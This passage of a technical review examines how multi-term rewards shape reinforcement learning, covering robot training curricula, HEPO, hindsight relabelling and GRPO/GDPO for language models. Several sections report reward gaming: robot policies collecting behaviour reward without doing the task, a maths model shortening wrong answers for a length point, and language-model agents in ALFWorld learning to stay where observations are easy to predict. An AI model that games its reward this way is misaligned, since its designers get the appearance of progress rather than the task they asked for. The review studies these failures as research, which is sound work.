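These experiments show that one well-chosen extra term can help, and the Solo12 results show that removing all the penalties can make a robot move worse. None of the experiments starts with a reward of 20 or more terms and cuts it to ten, and it is still an open question how many of the 23 terms a walking robot needs.

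### Learning the task before the behaviour

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, kept every term and changed only when each one applies. Their method sorts the terms into two groups. The task reward covers success and any shaping that helps the robot achieve it, while the behaviour reward covers qualities such as smooth movement and low effort. The full reward is

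r = (1 − w) · r(task) + w · r(behaviour)

where the designer chooses a target for the weight w between 0 and 1.

In the first stage w is 0, so the robot trains on the task alone. The program moves to the second stage when progress levels off. To detect this, it averages the task reward over the latest 1,000 steps, smooths the curve and fits a straight line to the recent part of it, using a method that limits the influence of outliers. It switches once the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten checks in a row and the task reward is more than 1.5 times that of a random policy. The second condition prevents a switch at the start, when the curve is flat because the robot has not yet learned anything.

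The weight then rises steadily from 0 to its target over 200,000 steps, a process called annealing. Meanwhile, the robot still learns from steps it recorded earlier. The replay buffer stores the task and behaviour rewards separately, and the algorithm combines them with the current w whenever it reuses a step. For example, a stored step with a task reward of 0.8 and a behaviour reward of −0.4 counts as 0.8 in the first stage, 0.65 when w reaches 0.125 and 0.5 when w reaches 0.25. PPO could not reuse its data in this way, so Freitag and colleagues used two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3.

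They compared this curriculum with training on the full reward from the start, using three random seeds per setting. In the four tasks from ManiSkill3, a simulator for robot arms, the arm moves cubes or sets a peg upright. The mobile robot has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The team added a penalty for large motor commands to the simulated control problems from the DeepMind Control Suite.

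| Setting | w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3, 4 tasks | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, averaged | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Control Suite, 12 tasks | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control Suite, 12 tasks | 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

The method helps most when the robot can learn the task but the behaviour terms discourage it from exploring. In one Control Suite problem, a simulated finger must spin an object. In an earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained on the full reward from the start did not learn this task at all and collected most of their reward from the behaviour term. In the 2026 study, the two-stage method raised SAC's average full reward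 on this problem from 0.44 to 0.83. The 2025 experiments showed little benefit for balancing a pole on a cart, where small movements already work best and the penalty therefore does not conflict with the task.

A curriculum can also lower the average reward. In the 2026 results, which cover 17 tasks with two algorithms each, it lowered 10 of the 34 averages, several by less than the variation between seeds. According to Freitag and colleagues, this happens mostly when the policy trained without a curriculum exploits the behaviour terms without learning the task. A robot that barely moves can score well on smoothness and effort, so a policy that attempts the task may be better despite a lower return.

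### When the full reward is itself at fault

The curriculum makes a good policy easier to find, but by the end of annealing the robot trains on the same full reward as it would without a curriculum. If that reward favours the wrong behaviour, the curriculum will not correct it.

This may explain the ManiSkill3 results at a higher target weight, w = 0.75. Success was close to zero with or without the curriculum, although policies trained on the task alone had mastered it. The robots trained with the curriculum probably learned the tasks in the first stage and lost the skill in the second. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the work, also reported successful policies that got worse after the switch.

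The mobile robot's reward has a similar weakness. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode. At w = 0.5, the terms for speed, smoothness and staying near the planned path can add up to 0.75 per step, so 14 steps at that rate earn more than reaching the goal. Because an episode can last 300 steps, a robot that arrives later can earn more in total than one that arrives sooner. TD3 without the curriculum made smaller movements and took slightly longer than TD3 with it, which gave it a higher average reward but no higher success rate.

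The team had already made the goal reward independent of w. When it was multiplied by 1 − w instead, the better policy was to ignore the goal and pursue the behaviour terms. They also left out a collision penalty because, in their tests, it mainly hindered exploration and did not lead to better policies.

Delaying terms does not always help. Freitag and colleagues cite an earlier three-stage curriculum for driving lorries that its developers found largely ineffective. The results above come entirely from simulation. An alternative is to turn each behaviour term into a constraint with a set limit, but Freitag and colleagues object that energy use and smoothness have no natural limit.

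### Changing the reward during training

Annealing is meant to keep the critic's predictions accurate. Suppose a policy earns a task reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic learns to predict a return of about 100. If the full reward then gives 0.5 per step, the correct prediction falls to 50. But the critic's predictions fall slowly, because it learns from the new reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next step, which is 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5.

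When the critic's predictions are too high, it corrects them faster for actions that appear often in the data. Rarely tried actions can then look better than they are, and the policy may shift towards them and lose some of its skill. If every prediction were too high by the same amount, the policy's ranking of actions would not change.

The experiments provide only weak evidence that this does much harm. Freitag and colleagues compared an instant switch with gradual ones over 50,000 to 200,000 steps. All performed about equally well, though longer transitions did slightly better. The 2025 mobile-robot tests also showed no substantial difference. One likely reason is that the task reward remains part of the full reward, so much of what the critic has learned still applies.

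The length of the first stage mattered more. Switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results than switching after 500,000 or a million, though still better than no curriculum. In the 2025 study, discarding the old data in the replay buffer at the switch sharply reduced the mobile robot's success rate but hardly affected several simpler tasks. In the 2026 study, discarding it made training less stable but had little effect on the final result, perhaps because the slow annealing left time to collect new data. That comparison used only two seeds.

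### Few curves of individual terms

These instabilities come from deliberately changing the reward function. Volatility in individual reward terms is harder to document when the function stays the same, because few robotics papers plot each term separately during training. Seo and colleagues, for instance, show only the speed-tracking reward in their learning curves for walking.

The Solo12 researchers plot each weighted term, but they average the curves over three runs, which can hide swings within a single run. *Behavior evolution-inspired approach to walking gait reinforcement training for quadruped robots* (2024) plots the components of the total reward for a four-legged robot. Penalties for unwanted contact dominated early in training, when the robot mostly fell or hit itself, and the shares changed as it learned to walk. This confirms that a term's share can change greatly, but successful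 learning would produce the same pattern.

A sharp drop in reward is easier to recognise as instability. In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021), the reward for turning the robot's body collapsed after a period of steady progress and later recovered. At the low point, the robot was using its legs to turn in the wrong direction. The term that collapsed measured performance on the task itself, so a reward with fewer terms would not necessarily have prevented the drop.

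*GeCCo* (2025) describes how the value of a single reward term can change suddenly. Its four-legged robot has to place its feet on a series of targets and incurs a penalty for wrong contacts. When a new target appears, a foot still on the old one is now in the wrong place, which can produce a large negative reward before the robot has had time to move. The researchers therefore reduce the penalty for as long as the foot stays at its old target.

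The shape of a term also affects how much its value can vary. In Bohlinger and Peters's reward, the two tracking terms add up to at most 3, but the penalty for joint acceleration grows with the square of the acceleration. If a stumble raises the typical acceleration from 200 to 600 radians per second squared, the penalty at full weight rises from 0.2 to 1.8. According to the 2024 survey, designers often use bounded functions to keep training stable. Replacing negative reward totals with zero also limits the effect of a stumble.

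None of these studies measures whether swings in individual terms cause training to fail. A direct test would record every term in many runs and check whether the runs with larger swings produced worse policies.

### What the extra terms protect

The limits of real motors are a practical reason to keep some of the penalties. Ghansah and colleagues divide each leg joint's torque by the most its motor can produce and raise the result to the sixth power. For a single motor, the penalty at half the limit is about 2 per cent of its value at the limit, rising to 53 per cent at 90 per cent of the limit. A squared penalty would reach 25 per cent at half the limit and discourage a lot of harmless effort. Their policy ran at about 2.8 m/s on a real Unitree G1. They tested running at 4 m/s only in simulation, because it comes close to what the robot's motors can do.

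Seo and colleagues listed no torque or energy term for walking, and their policies still worked on the same model of robot. The need for such a term may depend on how close the robot comes to its limits. Ghansah and colleagues left ablations to future work, so their results do not show which of the 16 terms were necessary.

A reward with many terms can also give a robot more freedom than a fixed plan would. *FT-WBC* (2026) uses reward terms for foot placement, contact and slipping to avoid prescribing one pattern of steps.

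Some conflicts between reward terms reflect real conflicts in the task. In *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026), a humanoid was sometimes commanded to lean far forward and crouch low at the same time, and its policy could give up some accuracy to stay stable. Removing the stability terms from the reward would not remove the risk of falling.

*Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025) calls penalties on collisions, torque and the like critical for smooth, stable motion in a four-legged robot with an arm, but says designers have to tune them for each robot.

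## When the task reward alone is too little: heuristic rewards under a constraint

A walking robot earns some tracking reward whenever it moves at roughly the commanded speed, so it can learn from this reward even without the other reward terms. The case for shaping is strongest when the agent is rewarded only for success and random actions almost never succeed.

### Shaping on a real cart-pole

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) tested shaping on a physical machine built from standard industrial parts. A motor drives a cart along a rail, and a pole hangs from the cart on a free pivot. The controller has to swing the pole up by moving the cart left and right, then balance it near the middle of the rail. The algorithm modernises one from 2005 and, like DDQN, is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

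Lange and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Hitting the end of the rail costs 1 and ends the episode. In the unshaped version, an ordinary step costs 0.01, or nothing if the pole is within about 66° of upright and the cart is near the middle. In the shaped version, when the cart is near the middle, the cost falls smoothly as the pole rises. It is 0.01 when the pole hangs down, 0.005 when it is horizontal and 0 when it is upright.

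| | With shaping | Without shaping | Without shaping, one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that learned the task | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Episodes until the best policy | 93 on average | 162 on average | 72 and 107 |
| Steps to raise the pole for good | 66 | 68 | 67 and 60 |
| Average error while balancing | 1.6° | 2.2° | 1.6° and 1.5° |

Without shaping, four of the five runs first reached the goal after about 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes, and each improved quickly from then on. The fifth never reached it in 300 episodes. The unshaped cost was therefore easy to learn from once the controller had reached the goal by chance. Adding a single episode from a good controller to the initial data removed the disadvantage of learning without shaping, although Lange and colleagues tried this only twice.

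The shaped cost contains a common trap, because a pole that spins steadily in the middle of the rail has an average cost of 0.005 per step, half that of a pole that hangs still. Almost all the runs went through a phase of spinning the pole faster and faster, but they all eventually got past it. Shaping did not measurably harm the final policies.

The unshaped cost also has to suit the discount factor. With the discount factor of 0.98, a cost of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.5 over an endless episode, which is less than the cost of hitting the end of the rail. At 0.995 it would add up to 2, and a controller that could not yet raise the pole would incur less cost by crashing on purpose.

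### How hints shrink the search

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why hints can save so much data. It starts from an algorithm that adds a bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries the action more often, so the algorithm keeps exploring actions that might still turn out well. In the worst case, it has to visit every state.

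Their hint is a rough estimate, Ṽ(s), of the best return obtainable from each state. The true value, V*(s), may be higher than the estimate, but only up to a factor β:

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The algorithm uses the hint Ṽ(s) to scale the exploration bonus and to cap its value estimates at βṼ(s). Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8, and the left passage leads to a state with a hint of 0.3. If β is 2, nothing down that passage can be worth more than 0.6, so once the algorithm has tried the passage often enough to determine where it leads, it can ignore every state beyond. If β is 3, the cap is 0.9 and the algorithm has to keep searching.

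In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good hint can rule out half the states in this way. Gupta and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much reward the algorithm loses while it learns, and the main part of that limit depends only on the states left after pruning. In their simulations, the hints helped most in a corridor that ran in both directions from the start, and much less in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal.

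The proof assumes a finite number of states, a fixed episode length, a special algorithm and a hint that gives an upper bound on the return. A sum of 20 hand-written terms doesn't give PPO such a bound, so the result explains how shaping can help but doesn't show that a particular reward function will help.

### Reusing failed attempts

The demonstration on the cart-pole worked because it put a success into the data. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a way to obtain successes without a demonstration. Its example is a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

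The method gives the policy its goal as an extra input. During an episode, the algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer with the intended goal and a reward of −1 while that goal is unmet. It then stores a copy of the step with a different goal, such as where the object ended up, and recalculates the reward. The copy is valid because the goal does not affect the physics. At least some of the data now contains successes, and the network can generalise from positions the policy has reached to those it has not. The method needs an off-policy algorithm, which rules out PPO.

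In one toy problem, the agent faces a row of switches, flips one at each step and receives −1 until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the problem with up to 13 switches on its own and up to 50 with the relabelled copies.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach and to lift a box to a point in the air. The off-policy algorithm DDPG learned none of the three tasks from a binary reward alone, but it learned all of them almost perfectly with relabelling. For the lifting task, half the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling also helped when every episode had the same goal, though learning was faster with varied goals.

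Andrychowicz and colleagues next replaced the binary reward with several shaped ones based on the distance between the object and the target. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version, with or without relabelling. They suggest two reasons. A distance-based reward differs greatly from the success condition, which is whether the object lies within a set radius of the target at the end. It also penalises moves in the wrong direction, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

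The best of these rewards, the negative squared distance, illustrates this. A box 20 cm from its target incurs a penalty of 0.04 per step (in square metres) if the arm leaves it alone. If a clumsy push is equally likely to move the box 10 cm closer or 10 cm further away, the average penalty rises to (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, so an untrained arm does better not to touch the box. The hanging pole, by contrast, starts with the largest penalty possible at the middle of the rail, so almost any swing reduces it.

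Andrychowicz and colleagues tried only simple shaping formulas, so their experiment does not show that shaping fails for robot arms in general. They point out that successful rewards for such tasks were usually more complicated, including one with five carefully weighted terms for stacking bricks. Some of the formulas they tried rewarded the reduction in distance, as potential-based shaping does, but replaced the binary reward instead of adding to it.

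Relabelling also applies to fewer tasks than shaping, because it needs many possible goals and failed attempts that reach some of them. A missed shot reaches another position on the ice, but it is harder to say which goal a crashed car has reached.

### A constraint in place of a weight

Where relabelling does not apply, designers usually add the task reward and the hints together. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the task reward r, and H(π) its expected return under the heuristic reward h, the sum of all the hand-written terms. The usual objective is J(π) + λH(π), and finding a good value for λ can take many training runs. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) proposes Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), which adjusts the balance between the two rewards during training.

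HEPO trains a second policy, μ, on the heuristic reward alone and uses it as a benchmark for the first:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(μ)

The main policy may collect as much heuristic reward as it likes, provided that it does at least as well on the task as a policy that followed only the hints. To turn the constraint into something that PPO can optimise, HEPO attaches a price, α, to falling short of it:

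L(π, α) = J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(μ)]

While the algorithm updates π, the benchmark J(μ) is just a number and has no effect on which π is best. Dropping αJ(μ) leaves (1 + α)J(π) + H(π). Both returns are discounted sums over the same steps, so this is equivalent to ordinary training with the reward

(1 + α)r + h

at each step. The price itself moves according to the gap between the two policies:

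α ← α − η[J(π) − J(μ)], but never below 0

Here η is a step size, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.01. Suppose the main policy has a task return of 0.4 and the benchmark has 0.6. Then α rises by 0.002 at each update. If the gap stays the same, α goes from 0 to 1 in 500 updates, at which point the task reward counts double. If the main policy then overtakes the benchmark, α falls again. In practice the estimates were too erratic to use directly, so HEPO takes the median of the last eight and passes it to a standard optimiser, which changes the size of the steps.

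The two-stage curriculum for robots also changes the weights during training, but it moves them towards a target the designer has chosen. HEPO can move them in either direction, depending on which policy is performing better.

The heuristic reward always stays in the sum. It has the same weight as the task reward at α = 0 and a tenth of the task reward's weight at α = 9. The constraint is also weak when the heuristic reward is very bad. If the benchmark policy never succeeds at a task with a success-only reward, J(μ) is 0 and any policy satisfies the constraint. Then α stays at 0, and the main policy trains on the unweighted sum r + h.

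### Two policies that share their data

Training the benchmark policy first would require extra data, so HEPO trains both policies at once. Each policy collects half of the episodes, so the total is the same as for a single policy under PPO. Both policies learn from all of the episodes.

Learning from another policy's episodes requires a correction, because the two policies choose actions with different probabilities. If the benchmark policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the main policy would have chosen it with probability 0.3, the main policy's update weights that step by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. PPO's clipping limits how much such a step can influence the update.

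An earlier method, EIPO, also trained two policies under a constraint, but its benchmark policy learned from the task reward alone and the two policies took turns collecting data. Lee and colleagues tested both choices within HEPO on three tasks. A benchmark trained only on the task reward was often too weak to be useful, and the results were sometimes worse than those from training on the heuristic alone. Taking turns also did worse, perhaps because the data collected by one policy could contain little that the other would do.

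### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and 20 tasks in which two robot hands work together, such as opening a door or a bottle. Both benchmarks come with carefully tuned heuristic rewards. For the walking and flying robots, the task reward measured progress, closeness to a target or tracking accuracy. For the arms and hands, it was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They ran each method with five random seeds per task.

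To compare tasks with different scales, results were normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and training on the heuristic alone scores 1. The average includes only the middle half of the runs.

| Training reward | Overall result on the task |
|---|---|
| Heuristic only | 1, by definition |
| Task only | Worse than heuristic only |
| Task plus heuristic, fixed weight | Slightly worse than heuristic only |
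| Task plus potential-based shaping | No better than task only |
| HEPO | Better than heuristic only |

A HEPO run had a 62 per cent probability of beating a heuristic-only run on the same task, averaged over the 29 tasks. This advantage is statistically significant, because the lower end of the confidence interval was above 50 per cent, but it is not large. On well-tuned rewards, heuristic-only training won more than a third of the time.

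The poor result for task-only training supports the defenders of shaping. On most of these tasks, training with hand-written terms led to better task performance than training on the task reward alone. The fixed mixture is a weaker comparison because it used λ = 1 on every task. Lee and colleagues chose that value after a search on only three tasks, and the mixture was sensitive to λ on all three. Tuning λ separately for each task might have allowed the mixture to match HEPO, but testing five values with five seeds each on 29 tasks would take 725 runs, compared with 145 for HEPO.

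The published reward code also shows that the heuristic often contains the task reward. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the task reward is progress alone. The heuristic includes the same progress term, along with rewards for staying alive, staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for effort. HEPO therefore gives progress a weight of 2 + α and leaves the other weights unchanged, which amounts to tuning one weight in the sum automatically.

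The heuristic reward doesn't have to describe the task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, Lee and colleagues used a bonus for unfamiliar situations as the heuristic. HEPO reached about the same score as PPO with that bonus, using a fifth of PPO's two billion frames.

### Twelve rewards for opening a drawer

A method like HEPO has little to correct when the reward is already carefully tuned, so Lee and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to write heuristic rewards for FrankaCabinet, an Isaac Gym task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. The task reward is 1 once the drawer is open more than 39 cm. The simulator's own heuristic has six weighted terms that cover the distance to the handle, the angle of the hand, the position of the fingers (two terms), the opening of the drawer and the size of the motor commands. It also adds bonuses as the drawer opens and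 sets the reward to −1 if a finger reaches too far past the handle.

The students had a short time to write a reward, train a policy, look at the videos and learning curves, and revise. One group trained with PPO and the other with HEPO, so that the set of rewards would not favor either algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained both algorithms on all 12 final rewards. They call the students non-experts, but the students' experience of machine learning and robotics varied, and some might have counted as experts by the standards of the Hungry Thirsty study.

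| Method | Average result | Probability of beating heuristic-only PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, heuristic only | 0.44 | 50% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HuRL, which changes the weight of the hints during training | 0.00 | 33% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

On this scale, PPO with the simulator's own reward scores 1. With the students' rewards, PPO scored less than half of that, while HEPO came close to 1 (95 per cent interval: 0.85 to 1.03). HEPO did significantly better than PPO on nine of the 12 rewards.

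Three of the rewards on which PPO fell short had much the same terms as the original but different weights. Lee and colleagues report that one of them gave the penalty on motor commands a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. HEPO matched or came close to the original result with all three. Two other students gave the distance term the wrong sign, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet.

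Better heuristic rewards still led to better policies under HEPO. Across the 12 rewards, HEPO's results had a correlation of 0.9 with those of heuristic-only training.

The study also doesn't show how much the constraint contributed. HEPO added a separate reward for success to every student's function, but the heuristic-only policies were trained without one. The study did not test simply adding the task and heuristic rewards together, which might have recovered some of the loss. All 12 reward functions were also for the same drawer.

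### Why an unchanged optimum may not help

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, a guarantee called policy invariance, yet it had the worst record with the students' rewards. Lee and colleagues argue that policy invariance is the wrong goal because it concerns the policy that training would find with unlimited data. A designer with a limited budget wants policy improvement, meaning that the policy at the end of training does better with the heuristic rewards than without them. In the 2024 conference version of *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, they say that with finite data an invariant method may not even match a policy trained on biased heuristic rewards. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also treats invariance and informativeness as separate properties of a good reward.

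The way PPO works offers one explanation for the result. Suppose the gripper moves from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 3, and ignore discounting. The shaping reward for the move is 1. But a state with a higher potential has less shaping reward left to collect, so an accurate critic lowers its prediction of the remaining return by 1. PPO learns from the difference between actual and predicted returns, and in that difference the two changes cancel:

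[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [−γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)] = 0

Potential-based shaping can therefore guide PPO only while the critic is still inaccurate. After that, PPO depends on the task reward, which an arm that has never opened the drawer has not received. An ordinary bonus for being near the handle does not cancel in this way, so it keeps drawing the arm towards the handle but can also keep it there permanently.

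However, the experiments do not fully test potential-based shaping, because Lee and colleagues used each heuristic reward as the potential without redesigning it. The theorem in its basic form requires a potential that depends only on the state, but the drawer reward includes a penalty on motor commands, which are actions. A potential designed for shaping might have done better, as one did in the small grid world.

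### What HEPO still needs

HEPO assumes that the task reward is correct. In the package-pushing task, the benchmark counted a throw as a success, so a constraint based on that measure would not have required the robot to push. The task reward for opening drawers similarly doesn't measure how the drawer is opened. The simulator's heuristic penalizes the arm for reaching too far past the handle, which prevents a bad style of opening, according to a comment in the code. When α rises, the task reward gains weight relative to this penalty, and the constraint does not stop a policy from opening more drawers in a worse way. Penalties that protect a real robot's motors would lose influence in the same way.

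The method also has to train the second policy. This requires no extra episodes, but each policy has its own critics for the task and heuristic rewards, and the computer has to store and update all of these networks. For a small robot controller, that may take less computation than searching for λ. Lee and colleagues expect memory use to be an obstacle for large language models, and suggest a single-policy version as future work. They also have not proved that HEPO converges to the best policy for the task.

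## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Teams that train large language models on several rewards usually add them together, without a constraint like HEPO's. An answer to a maths problem might earn one point for being correct, another for following a required format and a third for staying under a length limit. The weights cause the same problems as in driving or robotics, and a common training algorithm adds another by rescaling the total reward before using it.

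### How GRPO turns scores into training signals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. The model usually receives a reward only when the answer is complete.

PPO needs a critic to predict that reward, which here means training a second large network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

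Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. The algorithm makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the others less probable. PPO's clipping limits the change, and a further penalty usually keeps the model close to an earlier version. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

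### Two goals that count as one

The usual practice with several rewards is to add them and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the effect on a group of two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format.

If the first answer earns nothing and the second meets one goal, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so meeting two goals has no more effect on training than meeting one.

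A group of two is the extreme case, because any unequal pair of totals gives these two numbers. In a group of three with totals of 0, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1, 0 and 1, so the answer that meets both goals still gets a higher advantage than the answer that meets one. Larger groups mostly lose the comparison between questions. For example, totals of 0, 0, 0 and 1 on one question produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 2 on another.

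The repair, called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

If two answers differ only in format, the format reward gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and the correctness reward gives advantages of zero. If one answer scores higher on both format and correctness, the advantages add up to −1.41 and 1.41.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
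|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |

GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole batch of questions, so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

GDPO distinguishes fewer combinations of rewards than Liu and colleagues suggest. With equal weights, it gives zero advantage to all three answers in one of their examples, though they write that the advantages would be nonzero. The first two answers earn one reward and the third earns the other, so each totals 1. The first reward normalises to 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second to −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so every sum is zero.

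### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, compared the two methods on three kinds of task. In the first, models from the Qwen2.5 family learned to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how closely the call matched the right one, and the format reward was 0 or 1. In the second, three models solved maths problems. Two were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. A response got one point for the right answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The results below are for tool calls and for AIME, a hard school mathematics competition.

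| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calls | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool calls | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
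| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better on every line, by 6.3 points of AIME accuracy for the smallest maths model. On four other maths benchmarks, the two larger models scored within a point of each other under either method. All three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before, so GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers but did not eliminate it.

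The training collapse occurred with the 1.5B maths model. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell, because shortening an answer is easier than getting it right. Correctness then recovered, more fully with GDPO. After about 400 of the 500 steps, the GRPO model's correctness began to fall and its longest answers became much longer, while the GDPO model kept improving on both measures. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages.

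Part of GDPO's benefit in the tool-calling task may come from rescaling the rewards. The correctness reward has a range of 6 and the format reward a range of 1, so a plain sum favours correctness. Normalising them separately gives format more influence, but a larger weight on the format reward might have done the same.

### Making the easy reward depend on the hard one

Moderately reducing the weight of an easy reward had little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7B maths model, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 points. It clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

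Giving the length point to a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. A short wrong answer earns 1 point under the plain sum, the same as a long correct one, but 0 under this condition, so the model gains nothing by shortening its mistakes. With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent before training, and 12.3 per cent of answers exceeded the limit. With GRPO, accuracy reached 53.3 per cent and 29.2 per cent of answers were too long. Like the product in the wheeled robot's reward, the condition stops one term from making up for another.

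For the third task, writing code, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on the share of tests passed and a conditional length reward, then repeated the training with a third reward for code that ran without errors. On the CodeContests problems, with the third reward added, the share of faulty programs under GRPO fell from 14.1 to 3.9 per cent and the share of tests passed rose from 63.2 to 65.6 per cent, but the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 14.2 to 19.3 per cent. With all three rewards, the model trained with GDPO passed the same share of tests as the one trained with GRPO and produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong answers.

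### Later tests of the repair

Other teams have had mixed results with GDPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) found that it beat GRPO for training image-captioning models with three continuous rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, counts it among the ideas that failed.

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a coding task with seven weighted rewards, which ranged from valid syntax to running speed. The average scores for GDPO and GRPO on four coding benchmarks were within 0.2 points of each other for three of the four model sizes. The largest model averaged 47.6 per cent before training, 48.9 per cent after training with GDPO and 47.3 per cent after training with GRPO.

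Hu and colleagues see some value in normalising the total reward, because it makes the size of an update depend on how the rewards are related. When rewards rise and fall together, the variance of their sum grows and the updates shrink. They object that a reward with a wide range dominates this variance. In their small example, one reward out of three accounts for 91 per cent of it. They instead divide the summed reward by a quantity based only on the correlations between rewards. They report that their method averaged 0.8 to 4.2 points more than GRPO.

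The division can also inflate a reward that the designer meant to be minor. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with a reward of 10 for success. A small extra reward encouraged the agent to predict its next observation. It depended on the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next, much like potential-based shaping, and with a weight of 0.1 it could change an episode's return by at most 0.1. (The guarantee for potential-based shaping did not apply, because the score depended on the agent's own predictions.)

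When every attempt in a group fails, however, this extra reward may be nearly the only thing that differs between them. If four failed attempts earn 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, their advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, about as large as those for a real success. A weight ten times smaller would give the same advantages. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and in all three runs the success rate ended at 0 or 1 per cent. The agents had learned to stay where the next observation was easy to predict. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the extra reward.

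*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write fast code for graphics chips, also describes a training collapse that stopped when the researchers removed the division. But when Liu and colleagues removed it for the smaller tool-calling model, 0 per cent of its answers were in the correct format, compared with 76.3 per cent under ordinary GRPO.

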